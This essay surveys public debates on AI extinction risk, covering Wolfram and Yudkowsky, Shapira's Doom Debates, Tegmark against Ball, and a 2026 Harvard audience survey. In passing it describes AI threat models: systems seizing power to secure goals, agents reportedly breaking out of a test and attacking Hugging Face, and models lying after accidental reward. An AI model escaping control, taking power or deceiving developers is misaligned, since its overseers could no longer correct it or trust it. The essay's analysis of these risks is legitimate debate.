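Some readers who shared Leahy's worries still criticized him. One commenter on the notes disliked his "culture war-esque" persona and doubted that it helped AI safety. Another feared that the two camps were turning into hostile tribes and wanted proponents to correct bad arguments on their own side as well. The Society Library, a group that charts public arguments, mapped the points made in the debate for Machine Learning Street Talk. The map is a better record of the disagreement than most of what the two camps posted afterwards.

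Verdon had already debated the subject in September 2023, with Liron Shapira and several accelerationists on X. Shapira released the recording in December 2025 as Doom Debates' *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army*, and says Verdon has refused a second debate.

### Wolfram: what does it mean for a machine to want something?

Wolfram, who created the software Mathematica, talked with Yudkowsky for 4 hours and 19 minutes, and they spent much of that time on the meaning of words. According to the chapter list in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), they first reached existential risk after 20 minutes, but soon moved on to consciousness, ethics, mathematical truth and quantum mechanics for about 48 minutes. They later spent more than 20 minutes on whether to explain an AI's behavior by its purposes or by its mechanism. They began discussing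 goals and alignment 2 hours and 50 minutes in, about two thirds of the way through.

Wolfram's main idea was *computational irreducibility*, which means that the only way to find out what some processes will do is to run them step by step. If AI is like this, nobody can work out its behavior in advance. That makes it hard to defend Yudkowsky's prediction of a particular disaster, but just as hard to show that a system is safe. In another interview, *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment*, Wolfram agreed with the interviewer that a mathematical definition of alignment is impossible. He added that people don't want AIs to be like people, only like the people they wish they were. If he is right, alignment will be harder for engineers, which should give skeptics little comfort.

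Irreducibility also doesn't rule out every forecast. A chess player facing a much stronger program can predict that they will lose, even though they can't predict its moves. If they could, they would be as strong as the program. Yudkowsky's argument makes the same kind of forecast, because it concerns where a capable system ends up and not how it gets there.

Yudkowsky's argument works only if it makes sense to say that a machine is trying to achieve something, and Wolfram suspected that words like "wanting" made AI sound too human. According to the LessWrong post *Theories With Mentalistic Atoms*, Wolfram seems to have resisted Yudkowsky's conclusion because he mistakenly accepted only theories whose basic terms are not mental. The chess program again supports Yudkowsky, because "it wants to win" is a good theory of what the program will do, even though every step inside it is arithmetic.

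Wolfram also said that he was used to computers being smarter than he is, and that he thinks of the universe as smarter too. This treats intelligence as the amount or complexity of computation. A storm may carry out more computation than a brain, but it won't look for another way to reach a town after a mountain blocks its path. Yudkowsky was worried about systems that look for another way to reach a goal when the first is blocked.

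Some of the time spent on definitions helped Wolfram and Yudkowsky reach a more precise question, which *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* describes. Wolfram suggested that small accidents in training would leave an AI with at least one goal nobody intended. He then asked whether a goal picked at random from all possible goals would usually be deadly. Yudkowsky thought it would be, given enough intelligence. Wolfram did not share that intuition. He compared the range of possible goals to the range of possible mollusk shells, nearly all of which have some place in nature.

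This point was central to their disagreement, because if most unintended goals are harmless even in a very capable system, alignment can fail in many small ways without killing anyone. Wolfram had also conceded a good deal, since he now accepted that AI would probably end up with goals its makers had not chosen. At the end he told Yudkowsky to make his rough calculations more rigorous, because they did not share intuitions.

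The viewer who wrote *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* already believed that AI would probably kill everyone, but still couldn't see why almost every goal would make an AI "go hard enough" to do it. An AI asked to design a safe fusion reactor, but not build it, would seem to have no need to go that far. Commenters discussed a different task, copying a strawberry cell by cell. One argued that this might require decades of new technology, so an AI trying to ensure success would first have to protect civilization from nuclear war. The author answered that disabling the weapons would be easier than taking over the world. The reply was that governments could build new ones, and that an AI able to prevent that forever would in effect already have taken over.

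The argument depends partly on how far an AI will go for a little more certainty. An AI that is content with a 90 percent chance of copying the strawberry can just start copying it, while one that will do anything to raise its chance from 99 to 99.9 percent has a reason to seize power. Yudkowsky and Wolfram talked for four hours without settling how far an AI would go.

Viewers disagreed about who was to blame for the slow start. One commenter called Wolfram "deliberately obtuse", and another complained that he had not done the reading. A third thought Yudkowsky's long, contrived examples put off people who were new to his ideas. New Savanna's *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk [Machine Learning Street Talk]* (2024) was kinder to both. Its author had expected them to talk past each other, but thought they worked hard to avoid it and "find one another by the 4th hour". The author also thought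 the relevant parts would fit into 2,000 words.

Another commenter thought watching Wolfram meet the arguments for the first time was more informative than hearing someone repeat prepared answers. They gave a 20 percent chance that within 18 months he would publicly oppose ambitious AI research, and a 6 percent chance that he would become more optimistic. In a later podcast interview, TWiT's *Stephen Wolfram on the Future of Machine Learning*, he was still concerned with definitions and preferred the term "machine learning" because the meaning of "AI" keeps changing and once included computers doing math.

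Yudkowsky has continued to debate. In May 2026, Shapira discussed viewers' reactions to Yudkowsky's $10,000 debate with an anonymous AI director. One viewer commented, "Five minutes in, already unhinged." Yudkowsky wanted a second round.

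## Doom Debates: a podcast made for this dispute

Liron Shapira, a software entrepreneur who debated Verdon in 2023, has hosted *Doom Debates*, a podcast about the dispute, since mid-2024. He puts his own p(doom) at about 50 percent. In *Why I Started Doom Debates*, a talk to people who make videos about AI safety, Shapira (2026) said he finds well-informed guests, asks them "why their P(Doom) isn't 50% plus, the way mine is", and tries to change their minds.

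Shapira started the show because it annoyed him that people such as the investor Marc Andreessen would go on podcasts and dismiss the danger while the host nodded along. His 2023 debate with Verdon and other accelerationists had already helped him realize that debating was his calling, according to Doom Debates. He had also debated Hotz a couple of weeks after Yudkowsky did, and some viewers thought he had done better. At first he expected to argue with strangers from Twitter. After debating guests such as Robin Hanson, he decided that they were no better at debating than he was and began aiming to debate the heads of AI companies.

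Shapira says in *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?* that the show's mission is to lower p(doom). He means the danger itself, since he mostly wants people's estimates of it to rise. He hopes everyone will form a thoughtful position on extinction, ideally one that puts the chance at 1 percent or higher. He is therefore not a neutral moderator, and he is usually one of the two people arguing. Patel, by contrast, promised to stay mostly out of the way when Hotz debated Yudkowsky. In *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, Shapira described the more modest aim of getting the other person to agree on the crux. He said he did not try to convince anyone, because that was not a realistic goal.

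### One guest's ride on the "Doom Train"

Shapira divides the reasons for doubt into 11 "stops" on what he calls the Doom Train. A guest who accepts one of them gets off there, and a guest who rejects them all ends up expecting doom. In 2025 Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, put a number on almost every stop, as Shapira, in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, records:

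| Reason for doubt | Robins's estimate that it holds |
|---|---|
| 1. Human-level AI isn't coming soon | 15% |
| 2. AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% |
| 3. AI won't be a physical threat | 1% |
| 4. Intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% |
| 5 and 6. People will be able to stop a dangerous AI in time | 20% |
| 7. AI won't try to take over | 25% |
| 8. Researchers can align a superintelligence | 20% |
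| 9. Once they do, there will be peace | 80% |
| 10. An unaligned superintelligence will spare us | 1% |
| 11. Predicting doom is bad reasoning | No effect |

Stops 8 and 9 save people only if both hold, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.8, or 16 percent. Multiplying the chances that each way out fails gives

0.85 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.84 × 0.99 ≈ 0.29

Robins had drawn a flowchart that came to 38 percent, so it must have combined the numbers differently. Shapira warned viewers not to take such products too seriously, because the stops overlap.

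They argued longest about stop 4, which Shapira put at 2 percent. Robins thought there might be moral facts that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover and act on. When Shapira pointed to highly intelligent psychopaths, Robins answered that they are rare and that probably 95 percent of the smartest people are decent. Shapira then argued that people evolved to be decent because they depend on one another, whereas a superintelligence would not depend on others. This was his best argument, since it explained Robins's evidence without any moral facts. Robins said he could be talked down to 15 or 20 percent but would first want to hear from somebody who believed in stop 4, whom a two-sided debate would have included.

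Robins did not believe the 38 percent figure and cut it to 3 percent for three reasons: earlier predictions of doom had failed, expert forecasters gave very low estimates, and insiders at AI companies and in government seemed calm. Shapira attacked all three. He said humanity's survival so far is weak evidence because people in a world about to end would have observed the same thing. Robins agreed that his reasoning on this point was not properly Bayesian, but he weakened the discount for failed predictions only from 0.75 to 0.8.

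Robins changed his mind more about the insiders. Shapira read out endorsements of Yudkowsky and Soares's book by a former director at the White House National Security Council and a former under secretary of homeland security. Robins had said he would trust people with privileged information, so the endorsements impressed him. They shouldn't have counted for much, since both officials had left their posts and people who endorse a book are not a random sample. Shapira himself told Robins that such people are usually "winging it".

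By the end Robins had raised his p(doom) to 8 percent. He had made a mistake in the calculation, however, which neither man noticed. He called his discounts *Bayes factors*, which are supposed to multiply the odds of a claim, meaning the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. Robins multiplied the probability instead:

| | Combined discount | Robins's method | Applied to the odds |
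|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.09 | 3% | 5% |
| After it | 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.224 | 8% | 12% |

Shapira made a mistake of his own when he compared the rise from 3 to 8 percent to one from 50 to more than 90 percent. The same change in odds would take someone from 50 to about 74 percent. Robins added that his gut feeling was still around 5 percent, so it is unclear how much he changed his mind.

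Unlike a moderator, Shapira pressed Robins on the numbers that kept the estimate low and let the pessimistic ones pass. When Robins gave stop 10 only 1 percent and called it "just cope", Shapira agreed and moved on. A skeptical host could have used the same 11 stops to push the estimate down.

### Tegmark against Ball: should governments ban superintelligence?

Shapira mainly moderated the debate between Max Tegmark and Dean Ball, which he published on November 21, 2025. Tegmark and Ball argued over the ban on superintelligence that Tegmark's Future of Life Institute had called for in October, which would last until there was scientific consensus that superintelligence was safe and strong public support for it. This was a question of policy, unlike the resolution Tegmark had defended in Toronto.

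Ball first objected that a law banning superintelligence would have to define it. He imagined a system that had solved the outstanding problems in mathematics, sped up science, and was better than anyone at law and programming. He expected something like it by about 2030 and did not think it would be dangerous, but he argued that a law with a broad definition would ban it. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he said some form of superintelligence was very likely within 20 years.

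Ball also doubted that other countries would join a ban, and thought one might prevent the research needed to lift it. He argued that nobody can find out whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of one, and that if governments let only one approved group do that, the group would have a monopoly. His nightmare was a tyranny in which a few people controlled the technology and a large underclass had little say over their own lives, and he thought licensing would make this more likely.

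Tegmark answered that the law need not define superintelligence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes a company measure a medicine's benefits and side effects, and independent experts decide whether it is worth approving. The FDA does this without listing every injury that a medicine must not cause. The law could likewise make an AI company show that its system won't help terrorists make biological weapons or escape human control. Tegmark also cited nuclear power, where by his account a company must calculate that a meltdown will happen less than once in 10,000 years, and may choose any design that meets the limit.

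Tegmark's main example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness. He said, wrongly, that it had left more than 100,000 American babies without arms or legs, and neither Ball nor Shapira corrected him. The drug harmed roughly 10,000 children worldwide, and few of them were American, because an FDA reviewer had refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. That history supports Tegmark's proposal better than his version did.

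Ball thought the comparison with drugs failed for other reasons. Aviation regulators check engines and other parts against detailed standards rather than asking anyone to prove that a plane will never crash, and nobody knows what the equivalent standards would be for an AI that can do almost anything. Rules also preserve the assumptions of the people who wrote them. The FDA, he said, relies on trials in large populations, which are a poor fit for modern personalized treatments.

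His strongest objection was that a regulator wouldn't limit itself to extinction risk. He would not worry much if the Supreme Court voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, because he expected the justices to vote 9 to 0 that it wasn't. But a board of unions and other interest groups might block a useful model because it threatened jobs. Tegmark agreed that this could happen. His own statement made it more likely, because it required strong public support as well as safety. A drug company, by contrast, does not need the public's permission to sell a safe medicine.

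Ball preferred to let companies release products and pay for any damage they caused. Tegmark asked, "Who do they pay if we're all extinct?" Ball conceded that lawsuits cannot deal with disasters on that scale. For biological weapons he favored controls in the physical world, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. These could stop a terrorist with an AI assistant but would do little about an AI that had escaped control and caused harm in some other way. Ball expected safety standards to develop from experience over a decade or more. Tegmark asked whether that might be after superintelligence arrived, and Ball said, "Maybe. Yes." Waiting that long makes sense only if the first superintelligence is unlikely to be catastrophic.

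They also disagreed about an intelligence explosion. Ball said that every general-purpose technology improves itself, as when people use iron to make better iron, and none has run out of control. Tegmark replied that people had always been part of that process and had limited its speed. In a nuclear explosion, by contrast, one splitting atom sets off two, then four, then eight, without human involvement. Ball's examples are reassuring only if AI research continues to need people.

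Before that exchange, Shapira had asked both men for their p(doom)s. Ball said about 0.01 percent, and Tegmark said over 90 percent if governments did nothing. Tegmark cited a paper he had written with MIT students, in which one popular method of controlling superintelligence failed 92 percent of the time even in the most optimistic scenario. The numbers aren't quite comparable, because Ball meant AI taking over the world and killing large numbers of people, while Tegmark meant people losing control.

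In a recap recorded after the debate, Shapira called this gap the crux and misquoted Ball's figure as 0.1 percent. He thought the two would support very similar policies if they agreed on 25 or 40 percent. The gap explains much of the dispute, but someone with a p(doom) of 25 percent could still fear a government monopoly on superintelligence or expect a regulator to block harmless models. Robins had told Shapira that many policies, such as better security at AI companies, make sense whether p(doom) is 1 percent or 80 percent, and Shapira had agreed.

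A second crux was whether a regulator could stay narrow. Ball had said he was open to requiring some guarantees from AI companies, depending on the details. Tegmark later offered to start with one light requirement, a good quantitative case that a new system would not overthrow the US government. Shapira asked Tegmark for his p(doom) before Ball could respond, and Ball never said whether he would accept the offer. He replied only that companies would not release a model that seemed so dangerous. Tegmark answered that the makers of thalidomide hadn't known what it would do. Another weakness in Ball's reply is that AI can do harm without being released, as happened in 2026 when agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face.

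### Nine challengers and a room full of flags

On June 6, 2026 Shapira defended his own views at LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley that his show was sponsoring. He borrowed the format from *Surrounded*, a series by the video company Jubilee in which one person debates a circle of opponents. Shapira (2026) allowed 15 minutes for each of three claims:

1. Godlike superintelligence is coming soon.
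2. We won't align the first superintelligences.
3. Even if we do, the result will be lethal.

Audience members held flags, and when half of them raised theirs, the next challenger took over. Nobody voted on the claims.

Shapira's definitions made the opening claim hard to refute. One challenger thought that training a godlike AI might take more electricity than the world could supply, and did not expect one before 2032. Shapira replied that the human brain runs on 20 watts, and that 2032 was soon anyway. He told another challenger that even 2050 would be "pretty soon". That challenger made the better point that AI could surpass every programmer without becoming godlike at physical science. Shapira said he didn't find it interesting to argue over a few years, and the flags went up shortly afterwards.

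For the second claim, Shapira compared AI to a student who gets an A by cheating. Developers look mostly at what a system does, so it can learn to pass their tests without learning what they wanted. The best challenge of the round came from a challenger named Ishan, who asked why anyone should expect AI to have a hidden wish to kill people. He argued that a new model starts out blank, and that if it lies about its code, it does so because developers accidentally rewarded lying. Shapira could have answered that proponents worry about exactly this kind of accidental reward, and that an AI could want resources people are using without hating them. Instead he compared AI to the origin of life and predicted that self-copying programs would spread like weeds. Ishan asked for evidence, and the audience raised its flags while Shapira was still replying.

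The next challenger, Slava, expected future AI to be a team of agents whose messages people could read. Shapira agreed that such a team would be easier to inspect, but thought an AI trying to spread would avoid being so transparent. Peter Clarke argued that intelligent beings learn to value life, as people do when they give up timber to protect the spotted owl. Shapira said that AIs might set aside a habitat for humans, but those that did would be at a disadvantage against AIs that used every resource to multiply.

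Shapira did worst on the third claim. He imagined many people or countries with obedient superintelligences, in an arms race faster and less stable than the nuclear one. William, another challenger, pointed out that Shapira also expected a fast intelligence explosion. If so, the first superintelligence would have a month or more to stop its rivals, and an aligned one would use that time to keep the peace. This made Yudkowsky's 2011 prediction that one project would pull far ahead a reason for hope, provided that project got alignment right.

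Shapira answered that he was assuming many centers of power. Ishan returned to ask how everyone could get a superintelligence in the first place, and a challenger named Marius objected that Shapira had assumed something he needed to prove. When asked whether a single winner was the most likely outcome, Shapira said, "I haven't thought about it. I could go either way." Robins had made the same argument at stop 9 a year earlier, and Shapira had called it plausible.

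Losing this round did little damage to his overall case, because the third claim matters only if the second is false. Let *m* be the chance that the first superintelligences are misaligned, and *q* the chance that aligned ones still lead to disaster. Once superintelligence arrives, the risk is

*m* + (1 − *m*) × *q*

If *m* is 80 percent and *q* is 50 percent, the total is 90 percent. Disproving the third claim entirely would reduce the total only to 80 percent. The challengers had found the weakest part of his argument, but most of his p(doom) depended on another part.

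The flags kept the event moving. Ten turns lasted between two and five minutes each, and the producer announced that flags had ended six of them. This favored challengers who could make a new point quickly and cut off those who needed several steps or had reached partial agreement. Shapira admitted that some people were probably raising flags because they disliked his answers, yet only the challenger could be replaced. Still, some participants had evidently come to listen as well as to talk, since the next two challengers took up William's argument.

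### Can the host also be a contestant?

Shapira chooses the questions, decides when to move on, and can comment after a guest has left. He also has an audience to please. According to his appeal for donations, viewers had given over $200,000 by mid-2026, including $150,000 from one person. People who pay for a show about imminent doom may not want its host to become less worried. But he takes no income from the show, and he has never hidden his opinion. He often restates an opponent's argument before replying, a habit a listener had praised in Hanson in 2011. Because he takes part in the debates, weak arguments are less likely to go unchallenged, at least when they come from skeptics. Guests can also question him. The chapter list for an episode with the political streamer Destiny includes almost nine minutes on where Shapira himself would get off the Doom Train (Shapira, 2026).

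The objection that guests select themselves is harder to answer. Shapira has publicly invited Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and neither replied. He responds to absent skeptics in solo episodes, but they can't correct him there. He hopes a bigger audience will eventually make invitations harder to refuse. Until then, his guests are mostly people who enjoy argument or already take the subject seriously, so their changes of mind are little evidence of how everyone else would react.

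Several guests have changed their estimates. The February 2026 episode with Destiny, who had been agnostic, is titled "Destiny Raises His P(Doom) At The End." The following month, the economist Noah Smith returned to explain why his p(doom) had risen tenfold, according to the episode list in Shapira's *Doom Debates*. Smith had raised his estimate before he returned, so that conversation did not cause the change. Robins may also have changed his estimate again. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, which appears to be a sequel to his 2025 blog post, describes a year of rapid progress in AI agents and mathematics.

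Shapira's view has changed less. When he reissued a 2023 debate with the AI researcher Quintin Pope, he wrote that Pope made it "slightly less impossible to imagine a future where we don't all die." But *Living with a 50% P(Doom)*, an interview he recorded a couple of weeks after LessOnline, still has his old figure in the title. He has applied that figure to different periods, including the years to 2040 and roughly the next 20 years. He also says that anything from 10 to 90 percent would be reasonable, a range wide enough that he could lose many arguments without having to change his number.

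## The 2026 Harvard survey and other audience votes

On March 11, 2026, an audience at Harvard estimated the risk from AI before and after an hour-long event on the subject. The speaker was Nate Soares, co-author with Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, moderated. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the average estimate rose by about 6 percentage points, and that people who knew little about the subject changed their estimates the most.

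### What the audience heard and answered

Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience for another 13. Kestin had collected objections from colleagues and people in AI safety. One was that language models may be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI, because they learn from human writing and so might be better at interpreting what people want.

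The main survey question was how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Attendees answered anonymously by choosing one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". They were asked to assume that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded, so their answers are not quite p(doom)s. For example, someone who thinks governments are as likely to intervene as not, and puts the risk at 10 percent if they do and 70 percent if they don't, would answer 70 percent at Harvard but have a p(doom) of 40 percent.

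About 180 people came, of whom 129 answered the survey before the event and 113 after it. Kestin and Soares could match both answers for 89 people. With each answer counted as the midpoint of its range, the mean estimate in this group rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher range, 6 moved to a lower one, and 54 did not move. If each of the 35 who moved had been equally likely to go up or down, 29 or more would have gone up only about once in 17,000 such events, so luck is a poor explanation for the shift.

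The median rose much more, from 50 to 70 percent, but this exaggerates the change. The middle answer, the 45th of 89 in order, was in the 40–60 percent range before the event and the 60–80 percent range afterwards, and the two figures are the midpoints of those ranges. A median near the middle of this scale can only stay the same or jump by about 20 points. If the room was split almost evenly around 60 percent, one person moving from 59 to 61 percent could have caused the whole jump.

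The averages also don't show how divided people remained. After the event, 31 of the 89 still put the risk below 40 percent, at least 45 put it above 60 percent, and no more than 13 were in between.

### What matching reveals

If the organizers had held an ordinary vote on whether the risk was at least 40 percent, support in the matched group would have risen from 57 to 65 percent, a net change of 7 people. The individual answers show that 35 people had moved. The two Munk totals, by contrast, are consistent with almost any amount of switching. Matching also avoids comparing different groups of people, which was a weakness of the emailed Munk vote. At Harvard, 40 people answered only the first survey and 24 only the second, so differences in who answered could partly explain the change between the two full totals.

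Matching cannot show what the missing people thought. If the 40 who answered only the first survey kept their original estimates, the mean rise among the 129 would be 4.4 points instead of 6.4. If everyone outside the matched group did the same, the rise across the whole hall would be about 3 points.

Because each person's answers are linked, Kestin and Soares could also break down the changes by how much people said they had known about the subject before that day:

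| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Same | Moved down | Mean change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| All | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

The total includes one person who had heard nothing about the subject and who, judging by the other rows, moved up. People with little or moderate familiarity made up about half the group but accounted for more than four fifths of the overall rise. Some of them must have moved by more than one range, because moves of one range each could not produce a rise that large.

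The experts' result is much weaker evidence, since only two of the ten moved. If chance decided the direction, both would move down one time in four. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate objections such as the one about language models. People also described themselves as experts or not, and did so only after the event. Someone impressed by an unfamiliar argument might have decided that they had known little beforehand, which would make the pattern in the table look stronger than it was.

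Before the event, people's familiarity with the arguments made no clear difference to their estimates. Afterwards, people who knew the arguments less well tended to give higher estimates. If the arguments have a lasting effect, people who had known them for years should have started out more worried. Perhaps the effect wears off, or people later come across good replies. Or newcomers who choose to attend a talk about human extinction may be unusually worried to begin with, which would hide a real difference between people who know the arguments and people who don't.

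### Why did the estimates rise?

Soares, the speaker, wrote the study with Kestin, the moderator, so neither was a detached judge of what the counts meant, though this is no reason to doubt the counts themselves. No opposing speaker took part. Kestin put objections to Soares, but an opponent could have built their own case, challenged weak answers and made a closing statement against him.

People may also have felt pressure to give a higher number after listening to Soares for an hour. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that anonymity reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it. They think people's beliefs really changed, partly because those who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. The share who felt "very" or "completely" confident rose from 17 to 28 percent, and confidence grew most among people with little prior familiarity. But a misleading talk could also make people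 more confident if they believed it.

A predictable change in an audience's views is a reason for caution. Econlib quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok, who finds it peculiar that the undecided share falls so much in debate after debate. If people updated their beliefs as probability theory requires, they could not expect their beliefs to move in a particular direction. Someone who puts the risk at 50 percent may think a talk is equally likely to leave them at 40 or 60, since the average is still 50. If they expect to leave at 57, they should already be at 57. The Harvard audience knew from the book's title what Soares would argue. Ideal reasoners would have become more worried on average only if his case was better than they expected. If it wasn't, some of the audience probably failed to allow for hearing mostly one side.

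A control group would have helped separate these explanations. The organizers could have assigned half of the volunteers at random to hear a skeptic for an hour. If that had lowered estimates by 6 points, the Harvard result would be mainly evidence that a confident speaker can shift an audience's estimates. If the skeptic had changed almost nobody's estimate, the Harvard result would be better evidence that the case for risk is persuasive in its own right. Kestin and Soares also did not survey the audience again weeks later, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

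The audience was far from typical. One survey question used the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent of the matched group agreed. Kestin and Soares cite earlier surveys in which 70 percent of 1,001 US voters agreed in July 2023 and about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. Opinion may have shifted since, but the gap of more than 50 points with the Harvard undergraduates suggests that the event attracted people who were already concerned. Only 4 of the 89 were undergraduates.

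So many people agreed before the talk that it could win few new supporters, but it evidently made some existing ones more certain. Agreement reached 96 percent, and the share who agreed "strongly" rose from 73 to 85 percent.

Kestin and Soares also compare the audience with AI researchers. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers gave a median estimate of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for nearly the same question. The Harvard audience started at a mean of 50.5 percent. The difference could come partly from the instruction to assume unimpeded development, which only the audience received, and partly from more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to which group was closer to the truth.

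### Few debates have published both counts

The Munk Debate appears to be the only Oxford-style debate on AI and human survival from 2023 to 2026 with widely available totals from both votes. Three other votes allow a rough comparison, although none was about extinction and two took place before 2023:

| Debate | Resolution | Support before | Support after | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
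| Jane Street, 2011 | First movers in an intelligence explosion will gain unusually large control | 45 of 85 votes (53%) | 32 of 65 votes (49%) | −4 |
| Intelligence Squared US, 2016 | Don't trust the promise of AI | 30% | 59% | +29 |
| Munk Debates, 2023 | AI research and development poses an existential threat | 67% | 64% | −3 |
| The Free Press, San Francisco | The truth will survive AI | 68% | 45%, if the reported change is net | −23, if net |

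In the 2016 debate, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the writer Andrew Keen argued against trusting AI's promise. At the start, 30 percent of the audience agreed with them, 41 percent disagreed and 29 percent were undecided, according to Vice. They gained 29 points, which equals the undecided share, so their whole gain could have come from undecided people.

The resolution's wording may have inflated their gain. It read "Don't trust the promise of AI," so people who distrusted AI had to vote for it. IEET, a think tank co-founded by their opponent James Hughes, reports that this confused people in the hall. Some who distrusted AI may have voted against the resolution at first and corrected themselves later. If 10 in every 100 voters did that, their corrections would account for 10 of the 29 points.

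Lanier also won the Free Press debate, this time with the author Nicholas Carr. Their opponents were the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and Aravind Srinivas, the chief executive of the AI company Perplexity. The Free Press' *A Free Press Debate on Artificial Intelligence in San Francisco* reports that 900 people came and that Lanier and Carr persuaded 23 percent of the audience to switch to their side. If that figure is gross, some people may also have switched to the optimists, who would then have ended above 45 percent. If everyone who switched to Lanier and Carr had begun as an optimist, the pair won over about a third of the people who disagreed with them.

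The side with less support at the start won all four debates. In Toronto that side was less worried about AI than its opponents, and in San Francisco it was more worried. Four votes on such different resolutions are too few to establish a rule, but they are a reason not to treat the Munk result as a sign that audiences resist warnings about AI.

Several other debates came closer to the subject of extinction. In November 2023 the Soho Forum debated whether AI threatens humanity's survival in a way "that must be actively addressed by government" (Soho Forum 2023). The philosopher Susan Schneider argued for the resolution, and Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur and co-author of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argued against it. The Soho Forum counts only people who vote both before and after the debate, so its result would be more reliable than the Munk one in that respect. But neither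 its event page nor Reason's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, which presents the recording, includes a tally. A tally would also have been hard to interpret, because a listener could believe in the threat but vote no out of distrust of government.

A month earlier, the Cambridge Union Society (CUS), a student debating society, debated the motion that AI is an existential threat. Rebecca Gorman, the founder of the company Aligned AI, was among the speakers in favor, according to CUS's *This House Believes Artificial Intelligence Is An Existential Threat* (2023). Smaller groups have taken up the question too. Meetup's *Will AI Lead to Human Extinction?* announces a debate with seven-minute openings and votes before and after. Results from these events are hard to find.

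Some debating societies vote only after the debate. At the Oxford Union, members vote by leaving through one of two doors, as Cherwell's *Oxford Union* describes. After a debate on safe spaces in universities, the motion lost by 267 votes to 33. The Union also took a single vote when it debated whether ChatGPT is better than an Oxford tutor, and The Oxford Blue reports that the motion lost by 52 votes to 17. These counts show what the audience thought at the end, but not whether the speakers changed anyone's mind.

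### Why a worried public makes a vote harder to win

Proponents now often speak to audiences that already lean their way. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported on October 30 that more than half of US voters in a poll opposed companies building superintelligent AI. People can oppose superintelligence because of jobs or the power of large companies, so the result does not show that most voters expect extinction. But it suggests that a resolution to ban superintelligence, the policy Tegmark and Ball debated, could begin with majority support.

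In a show of hands at a student debate at University College London, about two thirds of the audience considered AI an existential risk, according to an organizer's recollection in *Some thoughts from a University AI Debate*. This rough figure is close to the 67 percent in Toronto. The organizer guessed that less than a quarter of the audience had read anything about AI safety, which suggests that people can be worried without having studied the arguments.

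This makes it harder for proponents to win on swing, as it did in Toronto. Let *s* be the share of the audience that supports the resolution at the start. Suppose that nobody is undecided, that proponents win over a fraction *a* of the people who oppose it, and that skeptics win over a fraction *b* of the people who support it. The swing is then

*a*(1 − *s*) − *bs*

which is positive only if *a*/*b* is greater than *s*/(1 − *s*). At 50 percent support, the more persuasive side wins. At 67 percent, proponents have to persuade people at twice the skeptics' rate just to keep their support level. At 93 percent, the Harvard audience's starting point on whether AI risk should be a global priority, they would need more than 13 times the skeptics' rate.

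The handicap is too small to explain the result in San Francisco. If both sides there had been equally persuasive, each would have needed to convert 64 percent of the other side's supporters to produce a net change of 23 points. If The Free Press was reporting a net change, Lanier and Carr were almost certainly more persuasive than Li and Srinivas.

Scoring by swing has sometimes given the win to the less persuasive side. *Winning a Debate* identifies six debates, out of 88 in the American Intelligence Squared series, in which the official loser had persuaded a larger share of both its opponents and the undecided. In all six, the loser had started ahead. In the 2018 debate on net neutrality, for example, support for the resolution began and ended at 60 percent. The opposition gained 8 points and won, although it had been less persuasive by both measures.

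How much an audience moves may also depend on how settled the subject is. An analysis published by Open to Debate found that votes on politics shifted least, with a median of 7.6 points. It suggests that people are easier to move on science and technology because they know less about them and have fewer party loyalties. The Harvard breakdown is consistent with the explanation about knowledge, since people with little familiarity moved four times as far on average as people with a great deal. If AI risk becomes a familiar election issue, speakers on both sides may find audiences harder to move than the one Soares addressed.

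## Alexander and Pinker, 2026: a refused debate continued in letters

On September 20, 2026, twelve days after Jacob Coxon's resignation post, the blogger Scott Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI risk. Pinker refused, but he gave his arguments in an open letter, and the two men carried on in print:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 20 | Alexander issues the challenge on X |
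| September 26 | Pinker declines in the magazine Quillette and lists four arguments against superintelligence |
| October 6 | Alexander replies on his blog, Astral Codex Ten |
| November 23 | Pinker answers in Quillette with a 52-minute read, after 8 minutes the first time |

Alexander, a psychiatrist, co-wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario with an ending in which a superintelligent AI exterminates humanity. Pinker had expressed doubts about such stories in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Alexander once defended Pinker against readers who had lost respect for him over AI. In an essay quoted in Stafforini's *Steven Pinker*, Alexander called him "a black box who occasionally spits out ideas" and told readers to judge the ideas and forget about respect. By October 2026, Alexander was calling Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable".

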